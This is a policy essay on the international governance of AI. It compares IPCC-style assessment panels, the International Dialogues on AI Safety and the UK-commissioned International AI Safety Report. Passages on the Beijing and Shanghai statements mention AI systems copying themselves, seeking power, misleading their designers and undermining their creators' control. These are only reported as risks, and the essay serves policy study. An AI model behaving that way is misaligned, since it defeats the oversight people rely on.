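A careful summary may even be more useful where the evidence is scattered and experts disagree. Ho and colleagues suggest that a commission could help build the missing research base by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and agreeing on common terms. But they doubt that a body with broad political representation could reach a meaningful consensus, and think that less formal panels might suit the pace of AI better. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper.

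Pouget and colleagues propose two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. A group of independent academics would produce the other at least once a year, focused only on the risks of advanced AI. This is a sensible way to get both political support and speed, but the academics would still depend on companies for much of their data.

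Another option is to leave governments out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes borrowing from the IPCC's process but having NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lead it. That would reduce political pressure more than commercial pressure, since many of the researchers who attend work for AI companies.

### The charge of artificial consensus

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, rejected the idea after Schmidt promoted it at a forum there. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel calls an IPCC for AI a "historic mistake". He argues that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty, and that official statements from such bodies encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptical scientists. His colleague Jessica Melugin adds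 that global regulation rarely achieves its goals and sacrifices too many of the benefits of innovation.

Melugin's objection largely doesn't apply to the proposal, since IPAIS would have had no power to regulate. The press release supports its charge of pessimism only by stating that many people have criticised the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* likewise says that IPCC reports understated the pace of climate change, relative to the upper range of model projections. Since approval sessions make it easier to delete findings than to add them, they seem more likely to make the summaries too cautious than too alarming.

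Broughel's worry about groupthink deserves more weight, particularly for forecasts. Experts disagreed in 2023 about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and a single agreed estimate would have hidden that disagreement. A panel can avoid this by publishing the range of views and the reasons for them, as the IPCC's rules require. Suleyman and colleagues wanted an "actionable scientific consensus" but did not include such a rule among their principles.

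Norman Lewis (2023) attacked Suleyman and Schmidt more directly in *AI hysteria is out of control*, an article for the British online magazine *Spiked*. He argued that experts themselves were making the most misleading claims about AI, and that a panel would give them an official platform. He called the IPCC a "debate-ender" that shields climate policy from democratic argument. He also suspected that fear of an apocalypse would lead to licences for advanced AI, which would protect the largest companies from competition.

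Lewis was wrong to say that the proposed panel would regulate AI, and governments have kept arguing about climate policy since 1988. His suspicion of the companies' motives is harder to dismiss, but it does not fit Suleyman and Schmidt's article well, because they did not ask for licences and warned against regulating too soon. A critic could just as easily suspect them of using a panel to postpone regulation.

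### Hassabis's first step

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also thought oversight of the AI industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC, the *Guardian* reported on 25 October (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He wanted an international research centre for AI safety to follow, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day an agency to audit AI systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

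This plan addresses one objection to IPAIS, because an auditor could examine systems directly and would depend less on what companies chose to disclose. But Hassabis also said the world had to act immediately on dangers that included help with making bioweapons and superintelligent systems. If the danger is that close, starting with an assessment body is slow unless governments begin building the later institutions at the same time.

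Nobody created a panel under the name IPAIS. By March 2024, the search for a single global institution had faded and many people expected several overlapping ones, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024). Hassabis continued to call for international cooperation. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said it "has to be international" because nations would otherwise compete, but he had no specific plan for it.

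By July 2026 Hassabis was putting a form of inspection first, led by the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

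## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for

The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) was under way at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on the day Suleyman and Schmidt's article appeared. It brought together more than 20 scientists and policy experts from China, North America and Europe, and ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute in Beijing. Four more dialogues followed, in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026), and participants signed a joint statement at each.

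The scientists who signed the statements mostly wanted institutions that would act on the dangers of AI. They did not ask for an IPCC-style panel in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement does not include one among the three requests it lists.

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Bengio and Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang is the founding dean of Tsinghua AIR and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

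Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This comparison fits better than the climate analogy because the Pugwash scientists knew without a survey of the literature that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, and they spent their time on how to limit them. The signatories in Beijing also drew on this history when they credited "scientific and governmental coordination" with helping to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe.

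### From a coordination process to enforcement

The Oxford signatories believed AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. Their statement is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. They called for "an international coordination process for advanced AI" and a "global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", but described neither in detail.

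The signatories were much more specific about national rules. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross certain "red lines". They also wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

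Five months later, the scientists in Beijing said what the red lines should be. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should be able to:

- copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- unduly increase its own power;
- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
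- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The Beijing signatories wanted countries to adopt matching rules, with an international audit to check them. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The organisers report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic when they heard the proposal at a private meeting the next day, though this committed their government to very little.

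The Venice meeting produced the most developed plan. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of precautions. These included registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing on tripwires, or warning signs that would trigger a response. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system was safe.

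A body of that kind needs an authority from each important country, and in 2024 it was unclear who would represent China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that China had no official national AI safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, reports that a coalition of leading Chinese institutions introduced an association to fill this gap in February 2025.

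In Shanghai, the main subject was AI systems that deceive people. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account, lists the scientists' three requests: assurance from developers that their models were safe, more work on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories thought some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

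The London scientists met at the Royal Society to discuss how terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in English and Chinese. They mostly left global institutions aside and asked leading AI countries, especially the United States and China, to develop their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities and to share threat information across borders. They also asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release.

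The short timeline probably explains the change. The London signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and countries can rarely negotiate a new international body that quickly.

### The nearest they came to an assessment

In Venice, the scientists wrote that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". This is the closest any request in these texts comes to a shared assessment. But it appears in a passage on how developers should prove that their systems are safe, so the consensus was meant to serve as a basis for a rule. The scientists did not say who should build it, whether governments should commission it or how often it should be updated.

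They praised the first two AI summits and the new safety institutes but did not mention the International AI Safety Report, although its interim edition, chaired by Bengio, had come out four months earlier.

More consensus would have helped in applying the red lines, because someone has to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial", or when a system has increased its power "unduly". For biological weapons, a researcher might compare what people without training can do using an AI model with what they can do using only the internet. The London signatories cite controlled studies of this kind, in which models gave substantial extra help with writing virology protocols and, by mid-2025, could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Two experts could accept these findings and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the line, because a protocol is a long way from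 a working weapon.

One problem with Suleyman and Schmidt's panel was that it would have relied on companies to volunteer evidence. The Oxford signatories instead wanted the law to make developers hand over their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. This information would have gone to "relevant authorities", but not necessarily to independent scientists or other countries. The proposal would have made a good assessment possible, but it did not create a body to write one.

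The dialogues are arguably a kind of assessment, but they handle disagreement differently from the IPCC. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits them with fostering scientific consensus on extreme risks, and the London signatories use the words "we assess". IPCC authors have to describe competing views and answer reviewers' comments, whereas participants in the dialogues agree their texts over a few days, and anyone who objects can decline to sign. Tsinghua AIR says that only some of those at the Oxford meeting signed.

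In the English version of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translator's slip that a careful review might catch, but the signatories gave no source for either version.

### Assessing, coordinating, verifying and enforcing

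People often discuss all international bodies for AI together, though they would do quite different jobs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* separates building scientific consensus from setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and giving countries or companies a reason to comply. Suppose the question is whether a new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus:

- An assessment body would read the available studies and write a report on what they show, how certain the findings are and where researchers disagree.
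- A coordinating body would get national authorities to use the same test and the same threshold, and to warn each other when a model exceeded it.
- A verification body would check whether a particular developer had really run the test, and whether the safeguards it described were in place.
- An enforcement body would impose a penalty, such as shutting the developer out of a market.

The same organisation could do several of these jobs, but their requirements differ. Assessment mostly requires good scientists, time and protection from pressure, while verification requires access to models, staff and records, which companies may regard as trade secrets and governments as matters of national security. The Venice signatories therefore wanted research on ways to check claims without exposing confidential information, using independent audits, software that records what developers do and perhaps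 mechanisms built into AI chips.

Governments can ignore an assessment, as several did with the international report on agriculture, but a country that breaks a red line while its rivals respect it may gain a dangerous advantage. Red lines therefore need much more reliable verification and enforcement, which governments are usually much less willing to accept than an assessment.

Scientists can ask for a body that coordinates or enforces and still support assessment. Ho and colleagues list the scientific panel under the Montreal Protocol as one model for an AI commission. That panel studies damage to the ozone layer and reports to governments that have already accepted binding limits on the chemicals responsible and can tighten them as the evidence changes. The IDAIS scientists could have proposed a similar panel to advise the authorities that guard the red lines, but they described the authorities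 without proposing a panel.

### Why they may have skipped it

The statements do not explain the omission. Bengio, at least, knew of the idea, having co-written Ho and colleagues' paper three months before the Oxford meeting. One possible reason, given the London signatories' one-year warning, is that a panel on the IPCC's schedule would have reported years too late. But a panel could work faster than that, and there are better explanations.

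The most obvious explanation is that the signatories already believed AI might threaten humanity's existence, so they had little use for a report on whether the danger was real. But most governments had not reached that conclusion, and they would have to set up and pay for the new institutions.

A better reason to ask for verification is that facts do not stop a race, which also weakened Miailhe's case for an AI panel. Even an excellent report on the risks would not let the United States check what was happening in a Chinese data centre, or let China check an American one. Verification can help stop a race because a government has less to lose from holding back if it can check that its rival is doing the same. The Venice signatories made this argument, noting that trusted verification had allowed countries to commit to agreements in earlier periods of tension.

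Coordination may also have to come before assessment because much of the evidence does not exist yet. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that the IPCC can combine many independently developed risk models. Some suggested that for AI, governments might first have to help identify risk scenarios, share information about incidents and maintain systems for reporting them. The registers and incident reports that the IDAIS scientists wanted would give a future panel evidence to assess.

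A panel built like the IPCC might also say little about the risks that worry these scientists most. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* observes that IPCC reports tend to favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because scientists can agree on those. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel looking for common ground might cover them only briefly and cautiously.

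But that disagreement is also the best argument for a panel. People who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks are probably more worried than the average AI researcher. Governments are unlikely to submit to international audits, or close their markets to a trading partner, over a danger that many of their own experts dispute. They would first need to see that agreement extended well beyond a few dozen signatories, or at least know exactly what the experts disagreed about. A broad and careful assessment could show them this better than a statement written by people who already agree.

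The explanation may be much simpler for the later dialogues. By the time the scientists met in Beijing, governments had already commissioned the Report and Bengio was in charge of it, so he had little reason to ask for one. This cannot explain the Oxford statement, which came out before the Bletchley summit.

### Who did ask for a panel

Other researchers did ask for an IPCC-style panel, most clearly Bak-Coleman and colleagues in a *Nature* comment whose title began "Create an IPCC-like body". They wanted a panel because they thought nobody yet knew enough about the effects of digital technology, whereas the IDAIS scientists thought they knew enough about AI to recommend red lines.

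Once the Report existed, most proposals by policy researchers concerned how to continue it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) considers building scientific consensus a particularly promising task for the new national institutes, because it is narrower than most other kinds of cooperation. Britain's institute led the first effort, and the paper leaves open how to continue the work while keeping representation wide. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, researchers at the Oxford Martin School wanted safety institutes around the world to produce such reports together, once or twice a year.

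The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue there ended, and released an action plan on global AI governance. The plan called for the early launch of a scientific panel at the United Nations, whereas the scientists at the dialogue had asked for verification. Concordia AI cautions that the conference issued the plan, not China's central government directly, but the event had strong official backing and the premier gave the opening speech.

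The difference makes sense because a UN scientific panel requires very little of a government, which can take part without opening any laboratory to inspectors, while verifiable red lines would restrict what China's own companies could build.

Many researchers still ask for the more demanding kind of institution. *Red Lines*, a joint appeal to governments, calls for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and does not centre on an assessment. In October 2026 around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Bengio supported this call too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and had signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400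 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) links the call to growing concern about cyberattacks.

By then Bengio had overseen three editions of the Report, and he was still asking for enforcement. This suggests he never thought an assessment was enough.

Scientists have also worked to agree on what research should come next, a task between assessment and coordination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers from several regions, describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report, which mainly covers what is already known. It also argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without giving up much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

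### The same people, and what follows from that

Bengio is the main link between the dialogues and the Report. He helped found the dialogues and signed all five statements, most recently in London, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records. The other three founders, Yao, Russell and Zhang, have served as senior advisers to the Report.

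Some signatories of the dialogues' statements also had ties to earlier efforts to build a panel. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the IPAIS proposal, signed the Venice statement. He evidently saw no conflict between having a panel assess the evidence and having an international body make countries take precautions. Karine Perset, who signed in Oxford, worked on AI at the OECD, which hosts GPAI's secretariat. Few people worked on these questions, so the same people would probably have been involved in several of these efforts whoever organised them.

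The Oxford dialogue did not necessarily lead to the Report, although its organisers hoped to "inform intergovernmental processes". The scientists had ways of reaching officials, since one signatory, Sana Khareghani, had run the British government's Office for AI. Noema makes the connection look closer by placing the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, but the scientists met at Ditchley Park, about two weeks before the summit.

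The case for direct influence is weak, though. Sunak had publicly suggested a panel before the Oxford statement came out. More importantly, the summit commissioned a review of existing research, which the statement had not requested, and did not set up the registration, audits or red lines that the statement had called for. The dialogues may have helped more generally by showing, shortly before the summit, that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a text about AI risk. They may also have made Bengio a more attractive choice as Chair, but he was already one of the best-known researchers in the field and had co-chaired a working group at GPAI.

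The overlap matters more for the Report's independence. Bengio has final say over its text, and he has publicly supported red lines, mandatory audits and an international enforcer. A reader who doubts that AI poses extreme risks could reasonably wonder whether his views affect which studies the Report emphasises. Those views do not disqualify him, since climate scientists who write for the IPCC often have strong opinions about emissions. The IPCC addresses this with rules for choosing authors and publishing reviews. The signatures on the IDAIS statements are a reason to check whether the Report has similar protections, not evidence that its findings are biased.

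Commercial influence is a smaller worry in the dialogues than it was in the IPAIS proposal. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs them, takes no money from companies' AI labs, according to IDAIS. Signatories from AI companies include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who both signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice. They supported audits and limits that would apply to their own employers, which people trying to protect their firms would be unlikely to do. But their signatures did not commit the companies to anything.

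## What the Bletchley summit commissioned

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a panel of experts from many countries to publish a report on the science of AI. The Bletchley summit ended a week later with plans for the report, but the panel's role was now only to advise. The UK government had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and in February 2024 it published rules that gave him the final decision on the report's scope, authors and wording.

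### From a panel to a Chair

The plan was public by 19 October, the day Suleyman and Schmidt's article appeared. *UK to launch international AI advisory group at Bletchley Park Summit* (2023), an AI-assisted news item, reported that Sunak would announce an advisory group modelled on the IPCC, in which a rotating team of academics and other experts would publish an annual report.

Sunak made the announcement on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. He wanted to "take inspiration" from the IPCC and set up "a truly global expert panel" to publish a "State of AI Science report". The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate the experts.

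An assessment also suited his domestic policy. In the same speech he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, so the panel could limit itself to reviewing existing research.

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration does not mention a panel or a report, and neither promise required them to commission an assessment.

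The UK, as host, announced the Report a day later in a statement, *“State of the Science” Report* (UK government, 2023). The countries at the summit "agreed to support" its development, but the UK commissioned Bengio. A group of leading AI academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partners would advise him.

Sunak's closing speech that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), still described the earlier plan. He said "the whole international community" had agreed to his proposal for an expert panel that would publish a report, and that Bengio would chair the "inaugural" one.

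The panel's role was still unclear six days later, when two of the people responsible for the summit appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, saying that the panel would provide the scientific expertise while a small secretariat would "physically type the report". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) instead has Bengio chairing a writing group of academics and the panel only advising, perhaps because nobody had yet worked out the details.

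None of these documents gives a reason for the change, but the most likely one is lack of time. One person with the power to decide can meet a six-month deadline much more easily than a committee that needs everyone's consent. One MP asked the committee's witnesses whether the report might be out of date by the time 28 people had agreed on it. Clifford replied that the government had wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and could commit to finishing before the next summit.

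The UK government commissioned the Report at Bletchley, and the common statement that "governments" did so overstates the role of most of them. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, a notice from the Montréal institute he founded, Bengio says that the UK government appointed him. According to the UK government's summary, the other countries "welcomed the UK's initiative". They offered political support and promised to nominate experts. Even the Declaration, as Clifford told the MPs, is not a treaty and creates no formal obligations. The IPCC has a firmer foundation, in a WMO resolution that the UN General Assembly endorsed.

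China was one of the countries that agreed to support the Report, although Quartz reported that it did not attend the summit's second day. Clifford told the MPs that there were two meetings that day. Sunak chaired one for "like-minded" countries on testing models before release, and the UK had never planned to invite China to it. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the other for ministers from all the countries, including China, and its main result was the agreement on the Report. A photograph from 2 November, reproduced in Schneider's interview *Matt Clifford*, shows Donelan meeting China's vice minister of science and technology at Bletchley.

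### What was left of the IPCC comparison

Sunak first planned a panel of experts, nominated by governments, that would publish its own report. The nominations would have given governments some direct influence over the report. The plan differed from the IPCC, whose members are governments and do not write the reports.

The plan announced at Bletchley on 2 November 2023 provided much less than the IPCC-style assessment some had called for. The UK government chose the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, and other governments could each appoint someone to comment on his drafts.

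The Report still resembled the IPCC in that it would bring together existing research, avoid recommending policy and give governments a chance to comment. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought this was enough for it to "play a role similar to the IPCC", as he said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. Clifford was more cautious, telling the committee that the IPCC had inspired the Report but that officials were "slightly careful about the analogy" because it did not fit in some obvious ways.

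Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's summaries hard to dispute at the UN climate talks, as Geden (2025) also notes. A government can more easily ignore a report if it has only commented on a draft. But no delegation could delay the Report as Saudi Arabia delayed the meeting in Madrid, and Bengio could hardly have finished in six months with such a delay.

### Where the idea came from

Sunak and Clifford both named the IPCC as their inspiration, but that does not establish who suggested applying its model to AI. Many people had suggested it by then, and several of them had some contact with the British government.

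The scientists of the Oxford dialogue are the least likely source, since their statement came out five days after Sunak's speech and asked for other things. The news item of 19 October shows that the government already had a plan by the time the scientists were halfway through their meeting. Neither Clifford nor Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, credited the dialogues when explaining the Report to the MPs.

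Clifford called the Report "a track 2 process across countries", using the diplomats' term for talks between experts who do not represent their governments. He had done some track 2 work with China that summer, and later told Schneider that the summit had "enabled and amplified a lot of track two dialogue" that was already going on. These remarks suggest that the UK's organisers knew about unofficial talks and valued them, but they don't show that the idea for the Report came from one of them.

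Bengio's appointment can also be explained without the dialogues. About six months before the hearing, the government brought in Ian Hogarth, an investor, to chair a taskforce on advanced AI, and Hogarth assembled an advisory board. Mian told the committee that this "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio".

Suleyman and Schmidt's article has a better claim because it asked for almost the same thing as Sunak's plan. But it appeared on the same day as news of the plan, so it cannot have prompted it. The two men might have discussed the idea with officials beforehand, or heard about it from them. The news item presents their panel and Sunak's advisory group as parts of the same story, which suggests a connection but does not show who had the idea first.

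Ursula von der Leyen had publicly called for an IPCC for AI on 13 September, more than a month earlier. Speaking to the MPs, Clifford mentioned her speech and said her language was very similar to Sunak's. He also said the Report matched what she had called for, but he did not say she had inspired it.

By the time of the summit, von der Leyen's priorities had changed. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she recalled that she had "thought about something like the IPCC", and said it had since become clearer what was needed. She listed independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems, international standards for testing, reports on serious incidents and a system of alerts, but did not include a regular synthesis of research.

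The most plausible account is that the idea was in wide circulation and the UK, which needed something concrete for its summit, adopted it. The dated evidence rules out the Oxford statement and the *Financial Times* article as triggers, but doesn't identify another.

### The mandate

The UK government's statement of 2 November is a single page, and most of it consists of limits.

The Report was to cover the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The Declaration defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. Clifford told the MPs that the definition had been contentious. The definition also covers different models over time, because newer models would soon overtake one that was at the frontier in November 2023. The older model would remain just as dangerous, and people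 would go on using it.

Pouget and colleagues point out that focusing on the most advanced general-purpose systems leaves out technologies such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already have large effects on society. The mandate still covers present dangers when they occur in frontier models. At the summit, British researchers demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Such bias falls within the mandate if it occurs in a frontier model, but not if it occurs in an ordinary program for screening tenants.

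The mandate did not cover the benefits of AI. The statement refers only to capabilities and risks, although a report with the name Sunak used, "State of AI Science report", might have covered benefits too.

The Report was to "summarise the best of existing research" and identify priorities for further work, but do no new research itself. This is a smaller job than Suleyman and colleagues had in mind, since the statement includes no request for benchmarks or forecasts. The authors still have to use a lot of judgement. They must decide which research is best, and in a young field a list of research priorities is a kind of advice, at least to the people who fund science.

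The statement ruled out recommendations on policy or regulation more firmly. The Report was meant to "help to inform" international and domestic policy. IPCC reports don't recommend policies either, but they do compare them. The statement neither calls for nor forbids such comparisons of AI policies, so Bengio had to decide how far the Report should go in making them.

The deadline was the next summit, which South Korea had agreed to host in about six months. Clifford described the early date to the committee as "a bit of a coup". He expected companies to release a new generation of models in the summer of 2024, and hoped the Report would give the most accurate account of the science just before they did. The UK also worried that the UN's new advisory body on AI would take too long to produce anything.

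The schedule was even tighter in practice, because the UK did not publish the Report's rules or the names of the panel's members until 1 February, less than four months before the Seoul summit. An IPCC working group can spend that long on a single round of review, including the time needed to address the comments.

The UK would provide the Secretariat. Clifford thought it would be a small team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that had commissioned Bengio.

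The countries agreed to support only one report, although the stated aim was to sustain a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase" and Sunak's word "inaugural" implied a series. The statement does not include a second report or the annual reports mentioned in the news item of 19 October.

### The rules of February 2024

In Montréal on 1 February 2024, Donelan and Bengio announced the panel's members. They also renamed the Report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, according to the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

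The term "advanced AI" had replaced "frontier AI", though Donelan still used the older term in the press release. The change gave Bengio more freedom, because the November statement had tied the Report to frontier models, whereas the rules do not define advanced AI and leave him to decide what the Report covers.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The press release describes them as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC, and the general principles resemble the IPCC's. The Report should be comprehensive and objective, draw on experts with a range of views and acknowledge the limits of its evidence. It should also state clearly where experts agree and explain the reasons for any disagreement.

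Bengio has "final decision-making authority" over the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. He also appoints the senior advisers who guide the writers. The IPCC instead divides control between governments, which agree the outline and approve the summary, and a bureau, which picks the authors.

Several of the other rules depart from the IPCC's as well:

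- Sources need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves so fast, but they must be "high-quality". The rules do not define the term. The IPCC also allows some sources of this kind, but its authors have to justify using them.
- Contributors' interests should be made public, along with their names. No rule excludes people who work for AI companies.
- The UK owns the copyright in the first two editions, as Crown copyright.
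- The process should be open, subject to "government confidentiality and security classification issues".

The UK also extended the timetable by planning two versions of the first report, one for the second quarter of 2024 and another for the fourth, when officials expected France to hold the following summit. This made sense with under four months to write a report, because Bengio could present early findings in Seoul and correct them later. The Secretariat had to look into options for continuing after 2024.

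Beyond administration, it helps to recruit the writers and advises Bengio on whom to choose. It also collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting changes and advises him on making the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio can reject its advice, but the civil servants doing this work will have some influence on how the Report reads.

The Report lacks most of the IPCC's review system. Its rules do not provide for review editors or require anyone to publish the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Readers can see who worked on the Report, but they cannot easily check how the writers dealt with criticism.

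### Who sits on the panel

The Expert Advisory Panel must meet at least twice while a report is being written, with Bengio chairing, and its members give feedback on drafts. In the UK government's press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". This overstated their role, since under the rules their nominees only advise. Another UK government page, published after the Report came out, also overstates the panel's role by saying it had "overseen" the work.

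Clifford had told the MPs that the nominees would be "largely academics" from outside government, without big commercial interests. He thought this would let every country take part on equal terms. But the panel announced in February 2024 included the UK's chief scientific adviser, the UN's envoy on technology and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members from July 2025, shows how far the panel had moved from Clifford's description. Nearly two-thirds of the 28 people countries had nominated by then worked for ministries or state agencies or were official advisers to their governments. The American member was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Only about half a dozen were researchers at universities or research institutes, including the members for Brazil, China and India. The South Korean member's job title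 is plainly a mistake, because it is the same as the Nigerian member's, adviser to a minister whose portfolio matches Nigeria's.

A panel of officials isn't necessarily worse than a panel of scientists. Officials know what their governments will find useful or hard to accept, and they can bring the findings back to those governments, which the UK lists as one of the panel's tasks. But appointing officials makes the panel look more like government representatives than independent scientists, and strengthens the case for keeping it advisory.

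Official documents give different numbers of countries, from 28 to 31. The lists of names explain nearly all of the differences:

| Document | Number given or listed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 (UK government) | 28 countries and the EU | |
| Statement on the Report, 2 November 2023 (UK government) | 29 countries and the EU | Mexico added |
| Rules for the Report, 1 February 2024 (UK government) | "31" nominees, plus one from the UN | EU counted among the 31; a thirtieth country added |
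| List of panel members, July 2025 (UK government) | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | OECD added |

The thirtieth country was almost certainly New Zealand. It is on the July 2025 list but on neither list from the summit, and it only joined the Declaration in October 2024. The description in the rules of the 31 as coming from "each nation present" at Bletchley is therefore slightly wrong. The press release of the same day refers to nations "invited" to the summit, which is probably more accurate.

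Clifford's count of 28 countries nominating experts leaves out Mexico. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister reporting on 9 November also used 28, but for the governments that had signed the Declaration, which is correct if the EU is not counted as a government. These numbers are all far below the IPCC's 195 members.

### What happens when a panel member objects

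Open models were one of the most divisive subjects at Bletchley. Some participants argued that publishing a model in full makes it easier for outsiders to examine and adapt. Others replied that nobody can take it back if it proves dangerous. Suppose a draft of the Report contains a paragraph saying that any dangerous abilities spread irreversibly once a developer has released a model openly. A panel member whose country has a successful open-model company thinks the paragraph is one-sided.

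The member raises this at a panel meeting. The Secretariat collects the panel's comments and passes them to the writers. Bengio may well agree, since the principles require the Report to present expert disagreements objectively. If he does, the writers add a few sentences on the advantages of openness.

If Bengio disagrees with a panel member about a paragraph, he and the Secretariat first look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they can't find any, he decides. The member later receives a near-final version and, if still unhappy, can have a differing view recorded in a footnote or an appendix, as some members later did. The member cannot overrule Bengio or delay publication.

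At the IPCC, the procedure would depend on where the paragraph appeared. If it were in a chapter, the government could comment on the second draft. The authors would have to reply in writing, and the IPCC would later publish the exchange. Governments would then accept the chapter as a whole without debating the paragraph.

The same government would have much more influence over the summary for policymakers. Its delegate could challenge the sentence in front of everyone, and the authors would have to defend it or reword it. After a side meeting, "spread irreversibly" might become "may be difficult to contain". If other delegations joined the objection and time ran short, the sentence might be cut.

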